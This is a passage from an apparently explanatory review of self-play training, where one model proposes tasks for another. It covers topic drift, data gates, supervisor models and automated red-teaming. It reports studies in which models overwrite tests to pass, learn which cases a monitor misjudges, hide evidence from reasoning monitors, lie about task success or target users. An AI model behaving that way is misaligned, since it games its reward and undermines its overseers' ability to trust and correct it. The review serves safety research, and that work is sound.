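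Skill and honesty also need separate scores. Truth and Deception could measure skill if evaluators reported results for the deceiver and the guesser separately. A bargaining test with a known defect could measure honesty by checking whether the model admits the defect. Tests on people are expensive, but simulated listeners may be good enough for frequent checks. In El and Zou's sales task, one trained model beat its starting model by 5.9 points with simulated customers and 6.2 with real people. This is only one result, and such tests would still miss behaviour that only an unusual user triggers.

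A developer could also exclude tasks that reward influence, or cap their number. Banning particular subjects is too narrow. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election job, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media, where a model can learn similar skills. A ban based on the source of reward would cover all three subjects, but if applied strictly it would also rule out judge models, which most open-ended training depends on. Capping these tasks at a small share of the training data may not be safe, since the therapy model learned to target 2% of users.

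Filtering out the bad conversations can redirect the behaviour, even though it seems more precise. When Williams and colleagues removed conversations that a judge considered harmful, the booking model stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. *Used Car Salesbots* recommends changing the incentive by adjusting the reward or adding honesty constraints from a third party. In the phone example, the solver could lose its whole reward if it failed to mention the battery, but this works only for facts the scoring program already has.

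### The case for keeping these tasks

Bargaining and understanding other minds are useful abilities. An assistant that negotiates a bill for its user needs to recognize when the other side is bluffing, or it will be easy to cheat. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) treats awareness of the opponent as a skill that models lack. Its benchmark has nine kinds of bargaining situation, including deception and monopoly, and training based on human preferences improved performance. Persuasion can also serve good ends, as the charity donations show.

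How much a developer loses by leaving out tasks that involve bluffing or bargaining depends on what the model is for. SPIRAL's smaller Qwen model averaged 34.0 on eight reasoning benchmarks before training and 44.5 after training on all three games. Training on noughts and crosses alone raised the average to 41.3, so about seven of the ten and a half points could be gained without bluffing or bargaining. A developer who mainly wants better mathematics could forgo the rest until someone has tested these models for honesty. But training a negotiator requires negotiation tasks, and the developer then needs a reward that lying does not increase.

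## How can drift from the intended subject be measured and limited?

A developer who leaves bargaining and bluffing out of a training run also has to make sure that the proposer doesn't reintroduce them. The learnability reward doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on a task's subject. The mix of tasks can therefore change a lot without anyone intending it.

Drift covers three kinds of change. The subject can change, for example when a proposer of programming puzzles starts to write about network attacks. The difficulty can change, sometimes for a poor reason, such as the tasks simply getting longer. The tasks can also lose variety, so that the solver keeps practising the same few skills. Each needs its own measure, because a run can look steady on one while changing quickly on another.

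### Measuring the three changes

The simplest way to measure drift is to count tasks by topic. The developer lists topics, has a model label a sample of tasks from each checkpoint, and compares each topic's share with its share in a reference set, a collection of tasks that represents the intended mix. For example, the developer might have the model label 200 tasks at each of two checkpoints.

| Topic | Intended share | Step 50 | Step 150 |
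|---|---|---|---|
| Text processing | 40% | 38% | 30% |
| Number puzzles | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Data structures | 25% | 24% | 19% |
| Network security | 5% | 6% | 18% |

If *p* is a topic's share at the checkpoint and *r* its share in the reference set, a convenient measure of the distance between the two mixes is

- *D* = ½ Σ |*p* − *r*|.

The distance from the intended topic mix is 3 percentage points at step 50 and 16 at step 150, which means that 16 of every 100 tasks at step 150 would have to change topic to restore the mix. Even without drift, a random sample of 200 tasks would be about 4.5 points from the reference on average, so the distance at step 50 is no more than sampling error would produce, but the distance at step 150 is strong evidence of drift.

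A small rise in a dangerous topic can be hard to see in the total. A subject that went from 0% to 2% of proposals would add only two points to the distance, but 2% of the 38,400 proposals in a 200-step Absolute Zero run is 768 tasks. A developer should therefore set a separate alarm for each unwanted topic. The list of topics also needs an "other" category, or the labelling model will assign new subjects to existing categories.

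To measure how difficulty changes, the developer has to give tasks from different stages of training to a solver that doesn't change. The training software already records how often the solver being trained succeeds, but the proposer's reward pushes that rate towards the same level throughout the run, so it can stay flat while the tasks get much harder. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gave a fixed solver 200 questions from each of five rounds of training, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

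| Round that produced the questions | Success rate of the solver being trained | Success rate of the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 47.0% | 39.0% |

The right-hand column shows that the questions got harder in the later rounds, although with 200 questions per round, chance could explain several points of the fall in that column. The middle column does not show this change.

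A developer measures variety by comparing tasks with one another. Counting shared words and phrases takes the least computation. Another method takes more computation. It converts each task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measures how close the embeddings are.

### What happens without guidance

Absolute Zero's tasks became harder during training, as its designers intended. Chae and colleagues showed this in an October 2025 analysis using two models that were no longer being trained, the finished 7-billion-parameter model and the untrained model it started from. The finished model also matched its answer length to task difficulty more closely than the untrained one did. The researchers did not sort the tasks by subject, so their analysis doesn't show whether the topics also changed.

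The same researchers tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell during training in both model sizes they tested. It stayed higher for the proposer than for the solver, and it fell less in a 3-billion-parameter run that did not train the proposer. A sharp fall may be an early sign of lost variety, but entropy measures how predictable the wording is, not what the tasks are about.

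R-Zero, in which the solver learns from majority votes, went wrong more visibly. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by their distinct pairs of neighbouring words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered. But by then the questions were becoming extremely long, and a longer text contains more distinct pairs even if the underlying question is the same. The questions also became harder for a fixed model, which the researchers attributed mainly to length. After step 50, the run would have looked healthy on variety and difficulty alone, so question length should be tracked alongside them.

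Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions could also look varied while exercising the same skills. R-Zero penalises a question for sharing too many phrases with others in its batch. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits shares few phrases with one about the wheels of different vehicles, but the same pair of equations solves both. The penalty also ignores earlier batches, so the proposer is not penalised for repeating questions from them.

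During R-Zero's training, GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. The repetition penalty fell over the same period, which should have meant less repetition. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. The 8-billion-parameter model dropped only 1.6 points from its third-round score.

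### Penalising repeated skills

R-Diverse, which Li and colleagues built in response, compares questions by solution method rather than wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function, replacing concrete things such as apples with plain variables. A second model turns the function into an embedding. The questions about chickens and vehicles then have similar embeddings because their functions are nearly the same.

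The system also keeps the embeddings of accepted questions from all previous rounds. If *m* is a new question's similarity to its closest predecessor and *a* is its average similarity to all of them, the proposer loses

- ½ max(0, *m* − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *a* − 0.25).

A question with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 lowers the proposer's reward by 0.25. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5, so a near-copy of an old question loses at least half of it. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget old skills.

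With a memory of earlier rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached a score of 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory. The method clearly helps, but GPT-4o still judged 53% of the questions to be duplicates, down from 59%.

However, the penalty could make drift in subject worse, because it pushes the proposer away from everything it has written before without limiting where it goes next. An unwanted subject escapes the penalty if the proposer hasn't written about it yet. Li and colleagues worked only with mathematical questions and didn't examine this. They also acknowledge that the Python translation may not suit subjects that are hard to formalise. A task about comforting a customer or winning an argument, for example, seems difficult to represent as a function.

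### Showing the proposer human examples

R-Few, a system by Yu, Liang and colleagues, limits drift by showing the proposer between zero and five human-written questions each time it writes a new one. If each number is equally likely, the proposer sees no examples about one time in six, which leaves some room for exploration. The solver trains on both human-written and self-proposed questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human-written ones.

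"Few" refers to the number of examples in each prompt. The examples are drawn from a pool of roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 web questions. At one question a minute, a person could read the smaller pool in about a working week.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human questions | 53.7 |
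| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 56.0 |

The 3.0-point lead over R-Zero is the difference in the average of all nine benchmarks, although the paper's summary describes it as a gain in mathematics. On the five mathematical benchmarks alone, the lead is 3.4 points. Question length and variety stayed stable during training.

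It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from preventing drift. The solver also trained on thousands of human questions that R-Zero's solver never saw, which might have raised its scores whatever the proposer wrote, and the published tests don't separate the two effects. The paper also describes a measure of how closely each new question resembles the human ones, but the printed reward formula doesn't include it. The evidence on variety therefore supports showing examples to the proposer, but doesn't show whether rewarding it for staying close to them helps.

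When Yu, Liang and colleagues drew the human example questions from a single field, the model tended to improve most in that field. Mathematics questions helped more widely, and some related fields, such as business and economics, helped each other. A developer can apparently steer a run by choosing the examples, though the experiment tested what the model learned and did not count what the proposer wrote.

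Documents can serve the same purpose. SPICE, which takes its questions and answers from a body of text, averaged 55.4 on the same nine benchmarks, according to its developers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes another document-based system, DARC, which trains its proposer to meet set levels of difficulty and then builds the curriculum offline. That would let a person check the share of each topic before the solver trains.

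### What a strict gate can hold

The data gate might limit drift better than the proposer's prompt. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the gate's contribution with that of reward grounding, which means basing the reward on a program's real output instead of the model's own judgment. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict what Python programs print. Their strict gate accepts a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format is accepted.

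A grounded solver is rewarded for matching the real output, while an ungrounded solver is rewarded when its answers to the same task agree. If 12 of its 16 answers are the same, each of those 12 receives a reward of 12/16, whether or not it is correct. The proposer's difficulty reward can likewise use either the real output or the one the proposer gives. A repeat of the experiment used a tiny language of 15 operations, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

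| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | grounded | grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | grounded | agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | own claim | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | own claim | grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | grounded | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
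| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate succeeded and every run without it collapsed. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement settled on the same wrong answers, while grounded solvers had a pool full of programs whose output varied between executions. Grounded solvers didn't collapse without the gate in the tiny language, which can't produce such programs. So a gate may be unnecessary if the environment already rules out bad tasks, but Python doesn't rule them out.

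When the gate was off and the solver learned from agreement, grounding only the proposer led to faster collapse than no grounding at all. The researchers think this is because the proposer wrote cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the solver to agree with itself.

They also deliberately let some failed programs through the gate. When 5% of the failures got in, accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 16 to 44 points. At 20%, accuracy was still 65.1%. At 40%, accuracy was 0.4%, although a broader average of several tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. A developer who tracked only the broader average would have missed the collapse in the skill the run was meant to train.

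These leak rates don't apply to a filter that checks a task's subject. The programs that got through did damage because they had no reliable answer, but an off-topic task can have a reliable answer and would then pass Pu and colleagues' strict gate. Their result still suggests carefully screening what enters the pool and comparing the reward with an independent measure from the start.

A strict gate can also leave few usable tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals in Pu and colleagues' strict run qualified for the pool. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty requirement, not the validity test, and suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on longer jobs, acceptance instead rose from about 45% to 80% as the proposer learned to meet the gate's formal requirements. Neither trend measures drift from the intended subject,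 and acceptance could equally rise because the proposer keeps reusing one formula that passes.

### Rewarding tasks for their effect

Two tasks of equal difficulty can teach quite different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward based on how a task would change the solver. An example's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights alters its error on that example fastest. The system calculates one gradient for a proposed task with its correct solution and another for a reference set, and rewards the proposer when the two point the same way.

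If *g* is the task's gradient and *h* the reference set's, a small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the reference set by about η(*g* · *h*). A task could score highly on this measure just by having a large gradient, so the reward uses only the angle:

- reward = (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| |*h*|).

In a toy model with two weights and *h* = (3, 4), a task with *g* = (4, 3) scores 0.96. A task with *g* = (4, −3) scores 0 because training on it would at first neither improve nor worsen performance on the reference set. A task with *g* = (−3, −4) scores −1.

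This replaced Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, though the solver still had to get each task right sometimes and wrong sometimes. The reference set contained only 32 mathematics problems, none of which the proposer saw. Over three runs each with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, coding accuracy averaged 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for Absolute Zero, and mathematics accuracy averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.7%. The mathematics results varied so much between runs that the 2.65-point gap is weak evidence. The method also took about a third more computing time. With equal time, its lead shrank to about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

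In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer could see the reference. It received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward compared each new theorem's gradient with that of the old proof. By the 75th round, 96% of eligible proposals were close copies of the theorem in the prompt, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed kept close copies below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. R-Few also shows its proposer the reference examples, so a reward for resembling them could lead to similar copying.

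This reward constrains the effect of training more than its subject. In the coding experiment, the tasks were Python puzzles and the reference problems were mathematics, so checking tasks against a list of topics would have marked every one as off-subject. A developer could build a reference set of harmful requests paired with refusals, and look for tasks whose gradients point away from the set's gradient. That might catch harmless-looking tasks that weaken refusals in ways no reader would notice. *CompassPlay* does not test this. A gradient also predicts the effect of one small training step, not of 200 large ones.

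### Leaving the proposer untrained

All these methods try to give the proposer a better incentive, but Zhao and colleagues also tested Absolute Zero without one. The model still proposed tasks, but only its work as a solver changed its weights. Its overall average was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when the proposer was trained too. Since the model had started at 39.8, it kept about four-fifths of the improvement.

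Two later papers include similar tests. The *CompassPlay* comparison has one run of Absolute Zero's method without proposer training, and Yu, Liang and colleagues switched off proposer training in R-Few.

| System and model | Benchmarks | Proposer trained | Proposer untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| | Mathematics | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| Absolute Zero's method, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding | 56.9 | 55.0 |
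| | Mathematics | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| R-Few, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| | General reasoning | 38.9 | 37.4 |

The text of the R-Few paper gives losses of 1.9 and 1.0 points, which are smaller than the losses in its table for the same test. They match the table's row for a different test. The loss is moderate by either set of figures.

Removing the proposer's incentive may therefore be a safeguard with little downside. Without a reward for difficulty, training wouldn't push the proposer towards tasks that the solver sometimes refuses, and without a penalty for tasks blocked at the gate, it wouldn't teach the proposer to disguise them. This could also save computing time. In *CompassPlay*'s run of Absolute Zero's method, estimating difficulty and calculating the reward took 44% of each step, and a developer who didn't reward the proposer could do this for only a sample of tasks.

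The evidence for this case is thin, though. The fall from 46.8 to 45.4 comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the other comparisons involve models of about the same size. None of them measured drift or safety. A larger model might gain more from a trained proposer. In Absolute Zero, the untrained proposer isn't frozen, because it shares its weights with the solver and changes as the solver learns. The solver would still train only on tasks it should answer, so there is no reason to expect its safety to erode less.

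Having a frozen copy of the starting model propose the tasks would be a stronger safeguard, but it would require running a second model. R-Few comes closer to this because its proposer has its own weights. If the frozen copy also received a fixed prompt, the developer could generate every task in advance and have a finished dataset again. However, a fixed prompt lowered Absolute Zero's scores, and nobody has reported the effect of combining the two changes.

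### On subject, and how tightly?

Developers of these systems measured drift because it got in the way of better benchmark scores. Their tools can show that the tasks have drifted, but tasks that stay on subject are not necessarily safe. Writing an exploit is a programming task, and a method for growing a dangerous virus is on subject for a biology tutor. The puzzles that made Absolute Zero's models less likely to refuse were exactly what the designers had asked for. A reference set can also contain hazardous examples, which the proposer would copy as readily as the rest.

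Measures of drift are useful for deciding which tasks to review first. If the share of network security tasks triples between two checkpoints, a reviewer can start with those tasks, which takes far less time than reading a random sample of all tasks. As with hazard filters, the developer should keep a second reference set outside the training process, because a proposer could otherwise appear close to the reference set just by copying it.

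There is also a good argument against keeping proposed tasks too close to the intended subject. Self-proposed tasks are attractive because the model finds useful practice that nobody thought to write down. Absolute Zero's models got better at mathematics by solving Python puzzles, and a gate that accepted only tasks resembling mathematics problems would have rejected all of those puzzles. At the extreme, the proposer returns its examples with only the names changed, and the developer might as well train on the originals. In the theorem experiment, rewarding closeness to the reference alone led to about 3 more solved target theorems on average than the ordinary difficulty reward. Rewarding novelty alone led to about 8 fewer, and rewarding both led to about 14 more.

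The more harm a stray task could do, the tighter the limit should be. With small Python programs that can't reach files or networks, a developer can let the topics vary and check them occasionally. With an agent that can use the web, it makes more sense to stop the run when an unwanted topic passes its alarm level, even if that means losing some useful surprises.

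## Does a second model watching the training loop help?

Filters and drift measures each cover one aspect of the tasks, and somebody still has to decide what to do when they flag a problem. Shi and colleagues' system, ANCHOR, gives a second language model a wider job. This supervisor reads and comments on what the proposer and solver write, so it could in principle notice a bad task, plan or answer.

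The supervisor is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any given word. The training doesn't change the supervisor. It reviews five phases of each step: the proposed task, the solver's plan, its further thoughts, its output, and the execution results. In the first four phases, the supervisor comments on individual items. For the execution results, the feedback is statistics on how many answers in the batch the verifier accepted.

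Another prompt condenses the comments into a short list of problems, which the system merges into the proposer's and solver's instructions for later steps. A comment may point out a fault but must not give the right answer or a correction.

The supervisor is therefore only an adviser. Its reviews are not part of the reward formula, and a separate validity check decides which tasks enter the pool. The supervisor's rules let it mark an item "retry", but the method as Shi and colleagues describe it has no step at which a bad review keeps a task out of training. If the proposer wrote a valid task about breaking into a server, the solver could train on it even if the supervisor objected.

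### What changed with supervision

The researchers trained each of six models in three ways: with the plain system, with a fixed safety prompt, and with the supervisor reviewing every phase of every step. The fixed prompt forbids behavior such as writing malicious code and tampering with rewards. It is a useful control because some of the benefit might come simply from mentioning safety in the instructions.

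| Model and method | Attack success (%): plain / fixed prompt / supervised | Shortcut cases passed, of 41: plain / fixed prompt / supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Coder-3B, Absolute Zero | 24.1 / 23.5 / 22.5 | 24 / 23 / 24 |
| 7B, Absolute Zero | 19.7 / 19.6 / 19.1 | 15 / 17 / 19 |
| Coder-7B, Absolute Zero | 21.1 / 19.7 / 16.2 | 22 / 24 / 25 |
| Coder-14B, Absolute Zero | 15.6 / 15.0 / 13.9 | 27 / 28 / 29 |
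| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 16.0 / 14.1 / 10.0 | 12 / 16 / 22 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 12.8 / 11.2 / 7.9 | 14 / 18 / 30 |

Attack success was lowest with supervision in all six models. In five of them, the fixed prompt alone produced about a third of the improvement and required almost no extra resources. The gains were small in the other Absolute Zero models, and the supervised 3B model's attack success rate was still well above its initial 15.6%.

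The Coder-7B result looks less impressive when split by test. Nearly all of the improvement came from HarmBench, where attack success fell from 23.3% to 10.5%. On SALAD-Bench, where most of the safety loss from self-training had occurred, it fell only from 31.1% to 29.9%. The SALAD-Bench scores of the 3B and general 7B models changed even less, by under a point. The R-Zero models improved on every test, but they had been getting safer on these tests without a supervisor.

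The most striking change is in resistance to shortcuts, a test of whether a model copies bad precedents such as refunds nobody asked for. Qwen3-8B passed 34.1% of cases after plain training, 43.9% with the fixed prompt and 73.2% with supervision. The supervised model also did better than the model before training. Shi and colleagues print the prompt for one of these cases, which is the same for the supervised and unsupervised models and contains no supervisor comments. The training therefore seems to have changed the model's habits and not just its instructions.

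However, the supervisor's rules list "unnecessary freebies" and "excessive apologies" as examples of what to look for, and the prompt used to write the summaries mentions unrequested compensation. These are close to the behaviour that the customer-service cases test. Comparing against the fixed prompt doesn't control for this overlap, because that prompt forbids reward hacking only in general terms. The overlap can't easily explain the whole gain, since Qwen3-8B also improved in the medical, financial and sales cases, but a test of a failure that the rules don't mention would be more convincing.

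Some of the safer replies may also be worse in quality. In one published example, a user wants to automate daily emails from fake accounts in the name of important people. The unsupervised 7B model gives detailed instructions. The supervised one offers a few notes on ethics and then says that "by following these steps" the user can build a legitimate system, although it has given no steps. The judge model rightly scored this reply as harmless, but it seems incomplete. None of the reported tests checks whether supervision makes a model refuse harmless requests or answer them badly.

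Supervision reduced ability modestly and unevenly. Compared with plain training, it lowered Coder-7B's mathematics score from 39.1 to 37.5 but raised its coding score from 59.5 to 61.0. Qwen3-4B lost 1.8 points in mathematics, and Qwen3-8B lost 0.9 in coding. Compared with the fixed prompt, the supervised models did better in seven of twelve coding and mathematics comparisons, which is hardly distinguishable from no effect.

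### Which reviews mattered

To compare the five phases, Shi and colleagues switched off the reviews of one phase at a time in Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the relative change over five scores: coding, mathematics, attack success, a harmfulness rating and resistance to shortcuts.

| Phase without review | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Execution results | 14.3% |
| Thought | 6.2% |
| Task | 5.2% |
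| Plan | 3.1% |
| Output | 1.7% |

Reviewing tasks may matter less than watching results for puzzles about lists, but the experiment provides little evidence about hazardous tasks. The supervisor had few hazards to find in Python puzzles, and its checklist for the task phase has only one item, detecting prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) or malicious intent. The average also counts coding and mathematics, where success statistics can help just by showing the proposer that its tasks are too easy or too hard.

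Execution results can't replace reading the task or its scoring rule, because a solver that breaks into a practice server in four of eight attempts has the same success rate as one that solves a sorting puzzle half the time.

Even if the supervisor objects to a hazardous task, the summary may omit its warning. The model that writes the summary is prompted to list the most common problems among programs that ran successfully and to concentrate on patterns. It is also told that malicious behaviour should be rare among these programs. A single exploit in a batch of puzzles with clumsy logic would therefore probably be left out. A developer who wanted to use the supervisor to find hazards would need to send its serious warnings directly to a person or to the gate.

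The same difference affects how often the supervisor needs to work. Shi and colleagues let a random draw decide whether each item got a review, and raised the probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If *s*(*f*) is the average score at probability *f*, they measured the gain from a step up to *f*′ as

- δ = (*s*(*f*′) − *s*(*f*)) / (*s*(*f*) × (*f*′ − *f*)),

which is the relative improvement per unit of extra reviewing. Most of the benefit had arrived by a probability of 0.3 or 0.4, and reviews beyond 0.8 added very little.

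This makes sense for advice, because a fault that affects many tasks will show up even if only a third of them are reviewed, but it does not make sense for blocking. In the earlier example of a run with 38 hazardous tasks, a supervisor that reviewed 30% of the tasks and recognised 90% of the hazards among them would find about 10 and miss 28.

Replacing the default supervisor with either of two stronger Qwen3 models improved 18 of 20 scores, mostly by small amounts. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score, for instance, rose from 44.9 with the default supervisor to 45.2 with a 235-billion-parameter one and 46.7 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any given word, so total size is a poor guide to which supervisor will work best.

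Supervision added little time to each training step. A step took 15.5 minutes instead of 14.9 for Coder-7B, and the largest increase was about 16%, from 7.3 to 8.5 minutes for the 3B model. These times understate the extra computing resources needed, because the supervisor used four of the server's eight graphics processors, as many as training did, for every model except the 14B one. Reviewing a third of the items would presumably need less hardware.

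### How good were the comments?

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex and a doctoral student from outside the project rate the supervisor's comments, using 160 records from each of three runs. GPT-5.3-Codex judged about 92% of the comments correct. The two reviewers gave average marks of 85 and 84 out of 100 for relevance to safety. These ratings cover only the comments the supervisor made. The researchers did not plant hazardous tasks to count how many it missed, which is more important to know about an overseer.

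The supervisor looks worse in a published record from the first training step. The record contains what appear to be plans for two separate tasks, one for a function that returns its input and one for a function that reverses a list and sums it. The supervisor treated them as a single plan that contradicted itself and marked it "retry". The summary then listed the use of many test cases as possible "tool abuse", although the assignment was to write ten varied inputs. Comments like these are harmless as advice about puzzles, but a system that used them to decide which tasks to accept would reject good ones.

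The results also come from a single research group, and from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Language models judged most of the safety tests. Training runs were not repeated, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. The supervisor had more parameters in total than any model it supervised, but a developer training its most capable model would have to use a weaker supervisor. It is slightly encouraging that the supervisor had few active parameters and that stronger supervisors brought only a modest benefit.

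### When the verdict becomes part of the reward

The proposer's reward did not depend on the supervisor's approval in these experiments, so the results don't show what would happen if it did. A developer might well want to try this, because a penalty is a stronger incentive than a line of advice. As with a hazard filter, training could then favour whatever the supervisor wrongly approves, if its mistakes follow a pattern the proposer can learn.

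Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties on a solver. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests and so pass without solving anything. Cheating earned 3.5 points, and a flag from the monitor cost 3. Suppose that the monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. The average reward for cheating is then

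- 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt earns half a point for code that compiles and another 3 if it passes, which happens about 35% of the time. It also has a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, so on average it earns

- 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honesty earns more reward, and simulated monitors with random errors did restrain cheating. Real monitors did worse, even though they were at least as accurate before training. The model still learned to cheat in most runs because it could learn which cases a real monitor got wrong. A supervisor's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once its verdict affects the reward.

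The cheating also became harder for other models to recognise. In three runs in which the judge used for training lost 43% of its accuracy, three judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34%. More capable judges lost less. A second judge kept outside the loop is still worth having, but if it flags no cheating, that is weaker evidence than it would be if its mistakes were unrelated to the training judge's. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a similar problem with monitors that read a model's reasoning, where subtracting their suspicion scores from the reward can remove the visible evidence faster than the behaviour.

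Rewarding a judge's approval can have the same effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems and trained on their own verdicts about the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou could see the gap only by checking the answers against a key that neither the judge nor the training used. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

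Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without written reasoning. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, and it was only about nine points when the model reasoned normally and was usually right. Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%. A supervisor of proposed tasks could do something similar, though nobody seems to have tried it, by writing down what skill the task would reward, based on the scoring rule alone, before reading the proposer's description.

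### A proposer that earns a judge's approval

All of that evidence concerns solvers. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with a proposer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer writes an easier, related one. A frozen model called the Guide, which started as a copy of the same model, scores how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is. The proposer's reward is its difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. If the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is 0.75, and with a Guide score of 0.4 the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 before rescaling.

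Without the Guide, the proposer began proposing long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to normal. The solver would eventually prove an estimated 67.1% of theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small gain given that such estimates vary by about one percentage point.

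A proposer can train on a judge's approval for 200 rounds without obviously learning to fool it. The Guide's scores were high from the start, which left the proposer little to gain by fooling it, and Lean still decided whether each proof was correct. The result is believable because Bailey and colleagues didn't rely on those scores alone, but also measured length and structure, which the Guide didn't control. People reviewed tasks only before the main run, when the researchers read the theorems proposed in a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them, and then wrote the Guide's criteria. They did not test for hazardous tasks.

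Penalties can work when they are based on ground truth. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalizing detected cheating reduced cheating to below 20% and preserved ordinary performance, as did removing examples of cheating from the data before training. But both methods used some access to the true reward or to whether the model had cheated. A developer screening for hazardous or manipulative tasks usually has no comparable ground truth.

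### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

A developer can avoid much of this pressure by using the supervisor's verdict only to advise the models or to block tasks. Advising the models doesn't change the reward, but they may ignore the advice. Blocking a task keeps it from the solver, and dropping it before the update removes part of the pressure on the proposer, as with a hazard filter.

Wong and colleagues compared penalising flagged attempts with dropping them from training, which is a form of blocking. Dropping them helped when the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The model no longer learned to change that activity to avoid detection, although it could still cheat in ways the probe had never recognised. Dropping attempts did not help when the monitors were judge models. The flagged attempts were a solver's answers, not proposed tasks, but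 the result is a reason not to assume that a judge becomes reliable once its flags no longer lead to penalties.

SCOPE already uses a judge model as a data gate, but the judge checks tasks for relevance, not harm. The best evidence for strict gates comes from Pu and colleagues, whose gate runs each program and needs no judge. In one experiment, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps, then began admitting 5% of the programs that failed its test. Until step 400, this run kept pace with one that stayed strict, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% for the strict run. This was a single run, and the bad tasks were faulty rather than dangerous. Still, it gives a developer who uses a supervisor to block tasks reason to be cautious about relaxing the gate, even if the first few hundred steps go well.

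## What does automated red-teaming teach about models that write tasks?

A supervisor model can comment on a hazardous task only if the proposer happens to write one. In automated red-teaming, developers produce such tasks on purpose. They train one language model, the attacker, to write inputs that make another, the defender, misbehave, and usually then train the defender to resist those inputs. The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which one model wrote half a million test questions for a chatbot.

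In automated red-teaming, the attacker proposes tasks and the defender solves them. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) groups R-Zero with attacker–defender training as part of a trend in which models improve by playing against each other instead of learning from human-labelled data.

| | Absolute Zero | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer writes | a Python puzzle | a request meant to draw out a harmful reply |
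| The right response is | to solve it | to refuse or answer safely |
| The reward comes from | running a program | a judge model |
| The proposer earns most when | the solver usually fails | the defender fails every time |

Unlike Absolute Zero's proposer, an attacker still earns its reward when its opponent fails every time, so once it finds a request that always works, it can keep earning reward by repeating that request.

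### Reward for success narrows the attacks

In the 2022 experiments, the first test questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but by then 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker had learned little beyond one pattern that worked.

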